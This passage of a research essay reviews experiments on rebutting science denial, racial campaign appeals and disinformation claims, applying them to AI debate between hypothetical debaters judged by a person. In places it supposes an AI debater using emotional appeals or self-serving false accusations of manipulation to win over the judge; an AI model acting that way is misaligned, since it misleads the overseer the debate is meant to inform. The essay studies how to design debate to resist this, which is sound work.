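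This doesn't prove that the two replies have the same effect. In the sixth experiment, either reply alone removed about 80 percent of the damage, so a second could add little. The pooled confidence intervals are also consistent with a small benefit from using both. Still, if Bob has already given good evidence about the street lights, these results give him little reason to name Alice's technique too, at least when the technique is bad reasoning that his evidence also counters.

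### A technique rebuttal with less in it

The technique rebuttals in the first two experiments also made a claim about the topic, ending with a remark that the disease was riskier than the vaccine. For the third experiment, Schmid and Betsch replaced this remark with a statement that the opponent's claims were "not tenable". The technique rebuttal then had no significant effect on attitude or intention. People who heard it also thought worse of the advocate's character than people who heard the other replies did.

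Schmid and Betsch's third experiment comes nearest to testing a bare call-out, since the reply explained the opponent's technique and then condemned the opponent's claims without saying anything in favor of the vaccine. The reply reduced the fall in intention to vaccinate by only 5 points. This low result may be due to sampling error, because the standard error was about 4 points and the true effect could be zero or as large as in the other experiments. Schmid and Betsch suspected that ending with a condemnation had sounded too disparaging. In the fourth and sixth experiments, all the advocates ended by recommending the vaccine, and the technique rebuttal did better again.

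### No sign of the expected mechanism

If technique rebuttals work by helping people see through an argument, the argument should seem weaker afterwards. In Schmid and Betsch's first experiment, listeners found the denier about as persuasive whether or not the advocate had exposed his techniques. In their second experiment and their climate experiment, the technique rebuttal did not significantly change how strong the denier's arguments seemed. Participants in the climate experiment thought the advocate's case was stronger when it included a technique rebuttal, but this did not explain why they resisted the denier.

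The third experiment measured persuasion knowledge directly, with questions such as whether the denier had meant to influence the participant's opinion. Technique rebuttals should have raised these scores but seem, if anything, to have lowered them, though that result disappeared once Schmid and Betsch controlled for participants' background. The participants may already have known that a man arguing against a vaccine on the radio was trying to persuade them. A judge in an AI debate likewise knows from the start that both debaters are trying to persuade.

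These measures could have missed a real change, because they asked about general impressions and most of the groups were small. But they provide no evidence that people who recognize a technique then discount it. An advocate who names a technique also shows the audience that someone knowledgeable disagrees with the denier, and that alone might account for part of the effect. The experiments had no condition in which the advocate appeared but said something irrelevant.

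### Conservatives and people wary of vaccines

Schmid and Betsch found no backfire from correcting people whose politics or prior beliefs conflict with the correction, although some earlier studies had. They divided the Americans in the fourth and sixth experiments into more and less conservative halves. When nobody answered the denier, he lowered intention by about 9 points more among conservatives than among liberals. A technique rebuttal, with or without facts, reduced the drop by about 14 points among conservatives and 7 among liberals.

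If the split between liberals and conservatives was the same in every group, a rough calculation puts N for intention at about three-quarters for both. The reply was therefore not necessarily twice as effective with conservatives, who had more to lose. The conservative half also included people slightly to the liberal side of the middle, because the participants were mostly liberal and the dividing line fell at 37.5 on a 100-point scale of conservatism. In the German samples, political views made no detectable difference.

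The results for people with less confidence in vaccines were similar. The denier influenced them more, by 13 to 14 points, and both replies did more to protect their intention to get vaccinated. For attitudes, the low- and high-confidence groups did not differ significantly. Anyone who scored below 75 out of 100 counted as having low confidence, so that group may have included few opponents of vaccination. Schmid and Betsch describe all the subgroup results as only suggestive.

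Even so, the results count against the idea that a technique rebuttal works only on people who already agree with the speaker's side. They don't show whether it can undo an appeal to party loyalty, because Mr Miller never claimed that conservatives oppose the dysomeria vaccine, and nobody could have had a party position on an invented disease.

### The climate experiment

The denier had almost no effect on people's willingness to act against climate change, so neither reply had much to counteract. Participants' offers to donate their prize from the study's lottery to an environmental organization showed no effect either. Betsch told Scientific American that climate denial is uncommon in Germany and that the denier hardly influenced the participants in the first place.

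Their attitudes changed a little. Support for action, which started at 92 out of 100, fell by 3.8 points when nobody replied and by 0.3 after the technique rebuttal. Technique rebuttals had a significant overall benefit, while topic rebuttals had no detectable effect. These figures would give the technique rebuttal an N of about 0.9, but that number means little because the denominator is so small. The experiment still suggests that exposing a technique can work on a second subject.

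### Outnumbering the denier and warning the audience

A debate that gives each side the same time can create a false balance, in which a position with little evidence looks as strong as one with a great deal. AI debate also gives equal time by design, so the debater with the wrong answer gets as many turns as the one with the right answer. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested whether a broadcaster could counter false balance by inviting more advocates than deniers, or by warning the audience about it before the discussion.

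In three experiments, 887 participants, nearly all of them German university students, watched a mock television debate about the dysomeria vaccine. The debate had either three guests on each side or five advocates and one denier. Only one guest on each side spoke in the first two experiments, and all of them spoke in the third. The experimenters divided the same arguments among the speakers. In some versions, the advocates did not reply.

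Outnumbering the denier did not reduce his influence in any of the experiments. The first gave a hint that it might help when an advocate also replied, but the much larger second and third experiments did not confirm this. Having more people on one side seems to add little when nobody contributes a new argument, which is a reason to doubt that an honest AI debater would gain from having copies of itself join in.

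Before the debate, participants in the second and third experiments read either a warning that explained false balance or a neutral text about data protection. In both experiments, the warning protected people's intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine. Its effect on their attitudes was significant only in the second experiment. The warning worked about equally well whether or not an advocate replied, so it did more than strengthen the rebuttal.

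A rebuttal was still much more effective. It accounted for 6 to 15 percent of the variation that other factors left unexplained, while the warning accounted for less than 4 percent. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the warning had a small effect because it was so general. It explained what false balance is but left the audience to decide whether the coming debate was an example.

The organizers of an AI debate could give a general warning like this without knowing which answer is right, and unlike a call-out, it would not come from a rival. But participants in these experiments had already learned that health authorities recommended the vaccine, so they could work out which side had the evidence. A judge who doesn't know which side has the evidence could take the same warning as a reason to doubt either debater.

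### The cost of a hostile tone

Accusing an opponent of manipulation is unfriendly, and the third of the 2019 experiments suggested that unfriendliness might weaken a reply. Schmid and Werner tested this more directly in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (2023), which reports four experiments with 3,226 American adults. Participants read an exchange on an invented social media site, about the dysomeria vaccine in the first three experiments and genetically modified food in the fourth. The advocate always explained what was misleading about the denier's claims and supplied facts. In the hostile versions, one or both speakers also used swear words, insults and capital letters.

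In the first experiment, a hostile advocate did about 3 points out of 100 worse than a polite one on both attitude and intention. There was no significant difference in the third experiment, which had more than twice as many participants. A polite rebuttal raised the intention to get vaccinated by 6.1 points compared with leaving the denier unanswered, and a hostile one raised it by 5.2. When Schmid and Werner pooled their results, most of the average effects of hostility were below 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest effect they had decided to treat as meaningful.

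The denier gained nothing from hostility either. In the third experiment, his misinformation did a little less damage when he was rude.

Participants rated hostile messages as much less polite and less competent, but still accepted most of the advocate's point. This makes it less likely that the technique rebuttal in the third 2019 experiment failed only because its ending sounded harsh. The lack of any supporting points for the vaccine may have mattered more.

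These results are only partly reassuring for a debater, because Schmid and Werner measured what people thought about vaccines and modified food, whereas a judge in an AI debate has to pick a winner. A resident might accept Bob's evidence about street lights and still think that Alice, who stayed polite, had debated better. Bob could then lose because of the drop in perceived competence. The insults also accompanied a full rebuttal, so we can't tell from the experiments how well an accusation would work by itself.

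### How well the results fit AI debate

The techniques in these studies are mostly faults of reasoning. Suppose Alice had said that the council must not switch off any lamps until it can guarantee that nobody will be attacked in the dark. Bob could call this an impossible expectation, and the judge could see that he was right, since no city can guarantee that even with every lamp lit. But when Alice describes a frightened daughter, she makes no inference for Bob to fault. The conspiracy theory about the authorities comes closest to this kind of emotional appeal, because it relies on distrust. However, every vaccine debate paired it with the demand for perfect safety, so the experiments don't show whether the reply to the conspiracy theory worked on its own.

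Most of the audience also began on the advocate's side. Average intention to get vaccinated before the debates ranged from 69 to 82 out of 100, so the advocate only had to help people keep a view they already held. A debater who answers a party appeal will often have to persuade people to give up a view they already hold.

The advocate in these studies was also always right. Schmid and Betsch did not test what happens when the denier accuses the advocate of relying on fake experts or selecting the evidence. If an audience believed that accusation as readily, technique rebuttals would help whoever used them, whether or not they were right. The 2019 results show a protective effect, but not whether audiences can tell true accusations from false ones.

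Mr Miller never defends himself either. After Mr Smith accuses him of demanding the impossible, Mr Miller moves on to his next argument, and Mr Smith has the final word. Alice, by contrast, could reply that she only asked for an estimate of the risk, not a guarantee, and that Bob had labelled her question to avoid answering it. The judge would then have to decide whether Bob had described her argument fairly, which nobody in these audiences had to do.

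## Calling a campaign message a racial appeal

American election campaigns are a harder test than debates about an invented disease. One candidate plays on white voters' feelings about race, the other candidate or an ally calls the message racist, and voters know that the accuser wants to win.

### Why naming the appeal should disarm it

The political scientist Tali Mendelberg set out the usual case for calling out a racial appeal in *The Race Card* (2001). She defined an implicit racial appeal as a message with a recognizable but subtle racial reference, most often a picture. For example, a candidate may talk only about crime while the screen shows a Black man's mug shot. In her account, the picture automatically brings stereotypes to mind, and many white voters let them affect their judgment. But almost all white Americans accept a norm of racial equality and reject messages that are openly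 anti-Black. If an opponent points out the racial content, voters become conscious of it and reject the message because it breaks the norm.

On this theory, a call-out should work on white voters with high racial resentment, a form of hostility towards Black Americans that researchers usually measure with four survey questions. The appeal attracts these voters, so they are the ones who could withdraw their support. Under Mendelberg's theory, the voter has to notice the racial appeal and also think it wrong, whereas in the persuasion knowledge model a shopper only has to notice the tactic.

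The main published challenge to that last step is *The changing norms of racial political rhetoric and the end of racial priming* (2018), in which Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek found that white Americans no longer rejected openly racial messages as they had in earlier experiments. If so, calling an implicit appeal racist only makes it explicit, and many voters will accept it in that form too.

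Not all recent evidence points that way. Brown University (2019) reported an experiment in which Wetts and Willer showed people political statements and then asked them about welfare. A veiled racial message strengthened the link between white participants' racial resentment and their opposition to welfare, as Mendelberg's theory predicts, and an open one did not. Surprisingly, the veiled message had its largest effect on some white participants who called themselves liberals.

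### The Willie Horton advertisement

Mendelberg's best-known evidence comes from the 1988 presidential election between George H. W. Bush and Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder, left a Massachusetts prison on temporary release in 1986 and never returned. The following year he raped a white woman and stabbed her fiancé, according to The Week's *The five most racist political ads*. Bush repeatedly told the story to portray Dukakis as soft on crime, and his supporters paid for the advertisement that made Horton famous.

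At first, Bush's campaign and the news media showed Horton without mentioning his race. In October, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson said that the campaign had sent "ugly race-conscious signals", and reporters began to describe the story as a racial appeal. Mendelberg compared voters whom the National Election Studies had interviewed at different stages of the campaign. Racial attitudes were less closely related to how voters rated the two candidates after the charge than at any earlier stage. Dukakis also stopped falling in the polls, though too late to win.

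In *Countering Implicit Appeals* (2015), Matthew Tokeshi and Mendelberg identify a weakness in this evidence. Reporters began to mention Horton's race openly at the same time as the accusation, and that alone may have disarmed the story. The interview dates also don't show which messages a particular voter had seen.

The third change was that Dukakis had begun to answer the attack on its merits, saying that the federal government and Ronald Reagan's California had run similar release programs, and that he had ended the Massachusetts program rather than started it. The New York Times reported this reply four days before it reported Jackson's charge. Voters interviewed in the last weeks may therefore have heard a topic rebuttal and a call-out at almost the same time, and we can't tell from the polls which one helped.

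### Six replies to the same attack

Tokeshi and Mendelberg ran two survey experiments to test the replies separately, using white Americans, most of whom they recruited online. In the main experiment, in 2013, 766 participants read a news story about an invented Senate primary. In the story, Peter Moore attacks the governor, Michael Wells, for pardoning David Jones, a former congressman with eight felony convictions, including one for an assault that put a police officer in hospital. A picture from Moore's advertisement shows Wells in a suit beside Jones's mug shot.

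The text never mentions race. Each participant saw pictures of a Black or white governor and a Black or white convict. The researchers made the pictures by blending photographs, so that 60 percent of the face was the same in the Black and white versions of each man.

Participants rated both candidates from 0 to 100, read one of six follow-up stories, and rated the candidates again. In the first story, Wells calls the advertisement "an attempt to stir up racial fears" and says that such charges divide people "race against race". The second has the same statement without the two references to race. In the third, Wells justifies the pardon by saying that the trial judge had recommended it and that a bipartisan parole board, including three members appointed by governors of the opposing party, had approved it five to zero. The fourth combines this justification with the charge of setting race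 against race. In the fifth, Wells ignores the attack and criticizes Moore's economic plan. The sixth is an unrelated article about YouTube.

Tokeshi and Mendelberg measured how far the gap between the candidates' ratings moved in Wells's favor. If someone first rated Wells 30 and Moore 50, then changed the ratings to 40 and 35, the reply gained Wells 25 points. In the table, "helped" means that the average gain passed a strict significance test that corrected for the large number of comparisons.

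| Wells's reply | White governor, Black convict | Black governor, white convict | Black governor, Black convict | White governor, white convict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the ad racial | helped | no clear effect | no clear effect | not tested |
| Same words without race | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Justifies the pardon | helped | helped | no clear effect | helped |
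| Justifies it and calls the ad racial | helped | helped | helped | not tested |
| Attacks Moore on the economy | helped | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Does not reply | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The racial call-out helped the white governor whom Moore had linked to a Black convict, the situation closest to the Horton case. It also did significantly better than the same statement without the racial references. The two statements differ by a few words and a matching change in the headline, so this is unusually direct evidence that naming an appeal can work better than just complaining about it.

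The evidence is fragile, though. In a preliminary experiment with 670 people, the racial call-out had no detectable effect even in that case. Tokeshi and Mendelberg give it less weight because it used less realistic, computer-generated faces and gave the candidates no party. The call-out also wasn't uniquely effective, since attacking Moore on the economy helped the white governor about as much.

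The statement without the racial references may be more relevant to Bob's problem in the street-light debate. When Wells says that an advertisement is an attempt to stir up fears, he is only calling out a fear appeal, and this did not clearly help any of the four versions of Wells. Each group had only about 35 people, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But the same groups were large enough to show that the justification worked in three of the four cases, and it worked in all four in the preliminary experiment.

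Tokeshi and Mendelberg had expected the justification to work because Kathleen McGraw had found in earlier research that politicians could repair their reputations after a controversial decision by giving reasons and facts. The justification is an unusually strong topic rebuttal because a judge and a bipartisan parole board had already agreed with Wells, so voters don't have to trust his judgment alone. It also contains some accusation, since Wells calls the advertisement "a distortion of the truth".

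### The accuser's race

The same accusation helped a Black governor less than a white one. The difference was statistically significant when both governors' convicts were Black, and borderline when the Black governor's convict was white.

One possible reason is that white voters think Black politicians are too ready to see racism. Tokeshi and Mendelberg cite an experiment by Nelson, Sanbonmatsu and McClerking (2007) about a white police officer who shot a Black man. White participants were more likely to consider the shooting racist when a white politician said it was than when a Black politician did. In the Wells experiment, however, participants who read the racial call-out did not rate the Black governor as significantly less competent or more liberal than the white one. These ratings do not explain the difference, but neither rating measured whether participants thought the governor was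 sincere.

Tokeshi (2020), in *Rebuttals as deracializing strategies for African American and white candidates*, found the same difference in two survey experiments. Explicit criticism of a racial attack restored support for white candidates but not for African American ones. A non-racial justification worked equally well for both groups, and so did a justification combined with criticism of the attack as racial.

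The combined reply may therefore be safer than a call-out alone, at least for a speaker whom the audience suspects of making unfounded charges of racism. In 2015 it was the only reply that clearly helped the Black governor with a Black convict, although its advantage over justification alone was not significant. With a white convict, the two replies did about equally well. Schmid and Betsch similarly found little detectable benefit from adding a second kind of rebuttal against science deniers. Adding a denunciation to good reasons seems to do no great harm, but most of the benefit probably comes from the reasons.

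Campaigners have also tested a reply that explains the opponent's motive. According to USA Today's *Trump and Russia used race to divide America*, activists visited 800 homes in Minnesota with two replies to a candidate who argued for tax cuts and railed against "illegal aliens". The reply that named the racial appeal and said the candidate was dividing people to gain power did better than the one that avoided race. The test, which the advocacy group Demos helped to design, supports speaking up over avoiding race, but it does not show whether the accusation works better than a justification.

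### Whom the racial pictures hurt

None of these results gives a neutralized share, because a governor who regains support may not regain it from the people he lost. Tokeshi and Mendelberg took their first ratings after the attack, so they measured how much support each reply brought back but not how much the attack had taken away. They also checked that the pictures worked as a racial appeal, and the figures from that check show where the attack hurt the governor.

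When the governor and the convict were both white, Wells's rating relative to Moore's rose by 17 points from the least to the most racially resentful participants. It fell by 21 points when only the convict was Black, by 36 when only the governor was, and by 43 when both were.

The same regression can be used to compare each racial version with the all-white one. Among the least resentful participants, the racial pictures left Wells 25 to 35 points better off, perhaps because these people noticed what Moore was doing and disliked it. Among the most resentful, the pictures left him 13 to 25 points worse off. The estimated effect switches from helping Wells to hurting him at about 0.6 on a resentment scale from 0 to 1, and only about a third of participants scored higher than that. So the racial part of the attack seems to have worked on a minority and backfired on many of the rest. These figures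 assume a straight-line relationship between resentment and the effect of the pictures, so they are least reliable at the two ends of the scale.

The gains from the replies in the main experiment are averages over all participants, including people whom the racial pictures had never turned against Wells. *Which Race Card?* (Arora 2019), a dissertation on racial appeals, describes the 2015 study as finding that all white participants responded similarly. But if a third of each group was highly resentful, only about a dozen such people saw each reply, too few to show whether the call-out worked on them.

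### Racial liberals moved and racial conservatives did not

*The Effectiveness of a Racialized Counterstrategy* (Banks and Hicks, 2019) directly tests who responds when a politician calls an implicit racial appeal racist. The experiment involved an appeal by Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election and varied the politician's party and race. Mendelberg's theory predicts that the accusation will reduce support for Trump among racially conservative white people. Banks and Hicks instead expected racial liberals to change their support.

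Their results supported their own prediction. The accusation did not reduce support for Trump among racially conservative white participants, but it led racially liberal ones to rate him more unfavorably. The pattern held when Banks and Hicks controlled for participants' attentiveness, party, and old-fashioned racist beliefs, and it appeared again in two replications.

An average neutralized share can obscure this pattern. In the street-light example, Bob's call-out halved Alice's overall gain without lowering her support in her chosen party. The average could be even more misleading here, because if the appeal never attracted racial liberals, their lower ratings of Trump would raise N without undoing any of the appeal's effect.

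Some of the drop among racial liberals could also be real recovery from the appeal's influence. Wetts and Willer found that veiled racial messages influenced some white liberals, and a call-out might undo that influence. To find out, an experimenter would need each group's ratings without the appeal as well as with it. But political liberals can score high on racial resentment, so Wetts and Willer's liberals may not match Banks and Hicks's racial liberals.

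The difference may not matter to an election campaign, since losing votes among liberals still lowers a candidate's total, but it does matter to a debater facing a single judge.

### Rejecting the norm or distrusting the accuser

Calling a message racist may fail to persuade racial conservatives because they reject the norm of equality, at least for the group the message targets. The accusation then gives them no reason to dislike the message. Or they may accept the norm but hear the accusation as a partisan attack, in which case someone they trusted more could still persuade them.

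*The "Racist Card"*, a conference paper from August 2026, makes the second argument. According to its abstract, recent tests of Mendelberg's theory have failed, and scholars have blamed the decline of egalitarian norms. The paper suggests instead that conservative and Republican leaders have learned to attack the people who enforce those norms, by saying that Democrats and liberal groups use the word "racist" for political gain and to silence conservative Christians. This is a possible reason why accusations might be losing force. The paper draws on interviews, ethnographic work and experiments, but the abstract gives no results, so it doesn't show how much force accusations have lost.

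The tactic is older. In 2008 Barack Obama said that an advertisement by John McCain's campaign was meant to scare voters by suggesting that he didn't look like the presidents on dollar bills. McCain's spokesman replied that Obama had "played the race card". The experiments of Tokeshi and Mendelberg end after one attack and one reply, so Wells's opponent never gets to answer the accusation.

Arora's experiments offer some of the best evidence for separating the two explanations, because they include different accusers. Two of the experiments used the same advertisement, in which the Republican congressman Duncan Hunter called his half-Arab opponent a "security threat" who was trying to "infiltrate Congress". In one, some participants then read that a bipartisan group of national security veterans had condemned the advertisement as racist and bigoted. In the other, the condemnation came from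 members of the media.

A third experiment was about Cindy Hyde-Smith, a white Republican senator from Mississippi who had joked that she would sit in the front row at a public hanging. Some participants only read about the remark. Others also saw a video that played her words over a photograph of a lynching, made by a group supporting her Black opponent. Each experiment had 1,000 to 1,040 participants. The table shows the percentage of Republicans who said they would be likely to vote for the candidate.

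| Message and accuser | Biography only | With the message | With the message and the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter's ad, bipartisan security veterans | 79 | 76 | 44 |
| Hunter's ad, members of the media | 69 | 63 | 56 |
| Hyde-Smith's remark, group backing her opponent | 68 | 64 | 58 |

Hunter lost 32 points among Republicans after the bipartisan condemnation, but only 7 after the media's. If about a third of each sample was Republican, the standard error of such a drop is 6 or 7 points. The smaller drops could therefore be due to chance, but the 32-point drop is much too large for that. Republicans had hardly reacted to the advertisement itself, so many were evidently willing to turn against it once the condemnation came from both parties.

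The bipartisan condemnation seems to have reduced support for Hunter among people with inegalitarian views too. Arora scored participants on an index of social norms and concluded that the condemnation worked specifically on the most egalitarian. However, support for Hunter varied about as steeply with the index whether or not participants saw the condemnation, and it was lower across the whole index when they did, which implies a similar drop at both ends. This result is hard to explain with a simple theory of norm rejection.

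The accusers differed in more than party, though. National security veterans know something about security threats, so their condemnation may have worked partly as a topic rebuttal, by persuading people that Hunter's claim was false. The two experiments also took place seven months apart.

Arora gives a different explanation, that voters learn from their own party which remarks are acceptable. When Republicans join the condemnation, they create at least a temporary norm against the advertisement. A 1994 experiment that Arora cites suggests that even one person can shift a norm. Blanchard and colleagues found that participants who heard someone express antiracist views became less tolerant of racist acts, even when they answered in private. If Arora is right, voters use the accuser's identity to judge what the norm is, as well as whether to believe the accusation. *The Trump Effect* similarly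 argues that racist speech by political leaders emboldens prejudiced citizens, especially when other leaders do not clearly condemn it.

Hyde-Smith's case is less informative about which of the two explanations is right. When the video followed the report of her remark, support for her fell from about 21 to 15 percent among the most egalitarian participants and rose from 82 to 88 percent among the most inegalitarian. The second group may have liked her more because she had broken a norm they reject, or because her opponent's allies had attacked her.

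Media condemnation also failed to lower Trump's ratings overall. In 2018 several television networks refused to show his campaign's advertisement about an immigrant who had killed two police officers. Participants who saw it and then read that the networks thought it racist rated Trump 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who had seen neither. People who saw only the advertisement rated him 4 points higher, so the condemnation itself added about 2. Arora treats the 6-point difference as a possible backfire and offers Republicans' distrust of the media as an explanation, noting that only 12 percent of them have a lot of trust in national news organizations. But the condemnation lowered Trump's rating by 2 points among Republicans and raised it by 10 among Independents.

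Banks and Hicks's results fit the distrust explanation less well. Their study varied the accuser's party, and if partisan suspicion were the whole problem, a Republican who called Trump's appeal racist should have swayed some racial conservatives. Banks and Hicks report no such exception. Voters may have seen any Republican who criticized Trump in 2016 as an opponent, or one politician may be less convincing than dozens of veterans.

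Experiments without an accusation are also useful, because distrust of an accuser can't explain their results. Valentino and colleagues found that white people no longer reject openly racial messages, which is evidence that the norm has weakened. In another part of the dissertation, Arora found that Republicans largely supported fictional candidates who openly insulted Mexicans and Muslims, but rejected those who attacked African Americans. The norm apparently protects some groups more than others. Yet Hunter's advertisement targeted Muslims, for whom the norm should be weakest, and the bipartisan condemnation still worked.

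So the norm does seem weaker than Mendelberg's theory assumed, but Republicans' response to the veterans suggests that distrust of the accuser matters at least as much. Tokeshi and Mendelberg's results also suggest this. Everyone in their main experiment read about two candidates from the same party, yet the accusation helped only the white governor. If white participants had simply rejected the norm, they would have had no reason to respond differently to the same words from a Black governor.

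Some voters may accept the norm but deny that the message breaks it. Fortune (2019) interviewed a Trump supporter in Pennsylvania who thought that the president's attack on a largely Black district of Baltimore was true rather than racist. He also said that people used to avoid disagreeing with Democrats for fear of being called racists. Researchers who asked only how he would vote could not separate his disagreement about the facts from his distrust of the accusers. They would also have to ask whether he thought the message was racist, whether he thought a racist message would be wrong, and whether he believed the accuser was sincere.

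In an AI debate, the accuser is always the rival, so when Bob tells the resident that Alice is exploiting party loyalty, he is in much the same position as a Democrat criticizing Trump to a Republican. He might do better by relying on someone else's credibility, as Wells did when he mentioned the board members whom the other party had appointed. If a former mayor from the resident's own party had supported dimming the street lights, Bob could quote her. That would give the resident a reason to think the plan wasn't just the other side's, without Bob having to accuse anyone.

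## Charges of disinformation and deflection made by interested parties

Bob gains whenever the judge believes that Alice is manipulating people, so he has a reason to accuse her of it whether or not it is true. A judge who knows this should discount the accusation. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability based on new evidence, gives the size of the discount.

### How much an accusation should count

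Suppose that half the emotional appeals in a long series of debates are manipulative and half are fair. A judge who knows nothing else about an appeal should then give it a 50 percent chance of being manipulative. Write M for "the appeal is manipulative", F for "the appeal is fair" and A for "someone accuses the speaker of manipulation". Once the judge hears an accusation, the probability becomes

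P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | F) P(F)].

Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a speaker's appeal is manipulative. A neutral monitor flags 80 percent of manipulative appeals and 20 percent of fair ones, so its flag raises that probability to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80 percent. An opponent who wants to win accuses the speaker in 95 percent of manipulative cases and 90 percent of fair ones, so the accusation raises the probability only to 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 51 percent.

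The opponent catches more manipulative appeals than the monitor does, but in 200 debates it makes 185 accusations, and only 95 of them are true. The judge would learn more from the absence of an accusation than from an accusation, because the absence lowers the probability of a manipulative appeal to about 33 percent.

The judge's conclusion also depends on how common manipulative appeals are. If only one appeal in ten were manipulative, the monitor's flag would raise the judge's belief to 31 percent, while the opponent's accusation would leave it just above 10 percent. All these rates are invented, though real monitors also raise false alarms.

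This is how a judge should respond if they know how often each accuser alleges manipulation. Real audiences have to guess, and they may be more trusting or more suspicious than the rule recommends. Researchers can test this by studying how audiences respond when politicians accuse news reports of being false.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for what a public figure gains by claiming that true and damaging evidence is fake. Such a claim may sound more plausible as people hear more about fabricated news and deepfakes (realistic videos made or altered by AI).

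In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report five survey experiments they ran with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched a video instead. The researchers then gave some participants an invented reply from the politician and others no reply, and told everyone about the deception at the end.

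Two of the replies claimed that the story was false and misleading. One appealed to general uncertainty, and Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* gives an example: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there." The other blamed the politician's rivals, with words such as "my opponents would say anything to hurt me." The second reply is closer to a call-out because it names a culprit and a motive.

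Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the differences in an index of these answers, in standard deviations.

| Claim of misinformation | Compared with | Gain in support |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to uncertainty, written story | No reply | 0.17 |
| Blames opponents, written story | No reply | 0.21 |
| Appeals to uncertainty, written story | Apology | 0.10 |
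| Appeals to uncertainty, written story | Plain denial | 0.06, not significant |
| Appeals to uncertainty, video | No reply | Not significant in either experiment |
| Blames opponents, video | No reply | Not significant in 2021; 0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read the story without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw either claim of misinformation.

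Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party, even though the reply implied that their own side had spread a lie. So people don't always dismiss a charge from the other side as partisan, although many racial conservatives seemed to do so when politicians called a campaign message racist. But members of the other party started from a very low level of support. On average they moved from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing, and a judge who moved that far would still vote for the other debater.

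In the third experiment, which had 2,996 participants, the appeal to uncertainty did better than an apology but not significantly better than a flat denial. A politician may therefore get most of the dividend from saying "I never said that", and little more from adding that misinformation is everywhere. Schiff and colleagues did not compare the version that blamed opponents with a denial, so it is unknown how much the charge most like Bob's contributed.

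They also asked whether people believed the story. In the last experiment, 44 percent of participants who saw no reply agreed that the politician "really said" the offensive words, compared with 36 percent after the appeal to uncertainty and 35 percent after the claim that blamed opponents. In three earlier experiments they had asked a vaguer question and found no significant change, so this result is less secure than the one on support. If it is right, it suggests that participants were too trusting. A guilty politician has about as much reason to cry misinformation as an innocent one, so the claim should hardly have changed anyone's mind. A judge who was equally trusting would let Bob benefit from accusing Alice of manipulation when she had argued fairly.

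The claims failed against video in three of four tests. The exception was just after the 2022 elections, when partisanship may have been stronger. Schiff and colleagues had expected video to be harder to dismiss because people think it is harder to fake. They note that the wording also differed, since the politician had to allege a deepfake rather than an inaccurate report, and a deepfake may sound less likely. A judge in an AI debate has a transcript, which can settle what Alice said about the street lights just as a video can settle what a politician said, so Bob would gain little by inventing a quotation. But the transcript doesn't settle whether she used fear in place of reasons, so a false charge that she did might still succeed.

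A third-party fact-check could help counter such charges. In the second experiment, the politician's gain disappeared among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. But the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations and borderline significant, too small to usefully estimate how much of the gain from a false charge a fact-check can undo.

### What the accuser risks

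If people thought less of anyone who made a doubtful accusation, accusers would have a reason to be careful. Egelhofer, Boyer and colleagues (2022), in *Populist attitudes and politicians' disinformation accusations*, looked for such a penalty in a survey experiment with 1,330 people. When a politician accused a news outlet of spreading disinformation, participants trusted the outlet less and thought its report less accurate, but their trust in the politician was "largely unaffected". Using the phrase "fake news" did not strengthen these effects.

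The accusations mostly hurt the accused outlet, and only participants with strong populist attitudes came to trust the media in general less. Schiff and colleagues also found that claims of misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. In a debate between two AI systems, though, the accuser only needs to hurt the accused, because Bob gains whatever Alice loses.

Other evidence suggests that listeners are more selective, and more readily believe an accusation against something they already want to reject. Researchers showed 715 people tweets in which a politician discredited a news message. Calling the message fake news had limited effects overall, but it lowered the message's credibility when the news conflicted with the reader's position. The resident in the street-light debate is inclined to agree with Alice, so Bob would be making his accusation to a less receptive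 listener.

Accusations also lose their value as evidence when debaters risk almost nothing by making them. Debaters who learn that they can accuse safely will do it in nearly every round, which is how an opponent ends up accusing in 95 percent of manipulative cases and 90 percent of fair ones. The organizers could discourage this by deducting points for any accusation that the transcript doesn't support. If Bob then accused Alice in only 30 percent of the fair cases but still in 95 percent of the manipulative ones, his accusation would raise the judge's belief that she was being manipulative from 50 to 76 percent, almost as much as the neutral monitor's flag would. Bob can also lose standing by being rude, as speakers did in the experiments on hostile rebuttals.

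### When the reply to criticism is another accusation

Whataboutism is answering criticism by accusing the critic of a similar or worse wrong. In 2021 Belarus forced a passenger plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry accused them of double standards and pointed to the forced landing of the Bolivian president's plane in 2013, which followed inaccurate reports that the American leaker Edward Snowden was on it.

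When one country criticizes another, both sides make self-serving accusations. The criticized country calls the critic a hypocrite, and the critic usually answers that this charge is a distraction. Researchers tested the first accusation in a 2021 survey experiment with 2,452 American adults, and both accusations in a 2022 experiment with 3,200.

Participants read two scenarios set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gives 60 million dollars to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it mistreats refugees in detention centres and plans to deport them. The United States criticizes the government and promises to punish it. The government (Russian, Turkish or German, depending on the version) then declines to comment, denies wrongdoing or accuses the United States of double standards.

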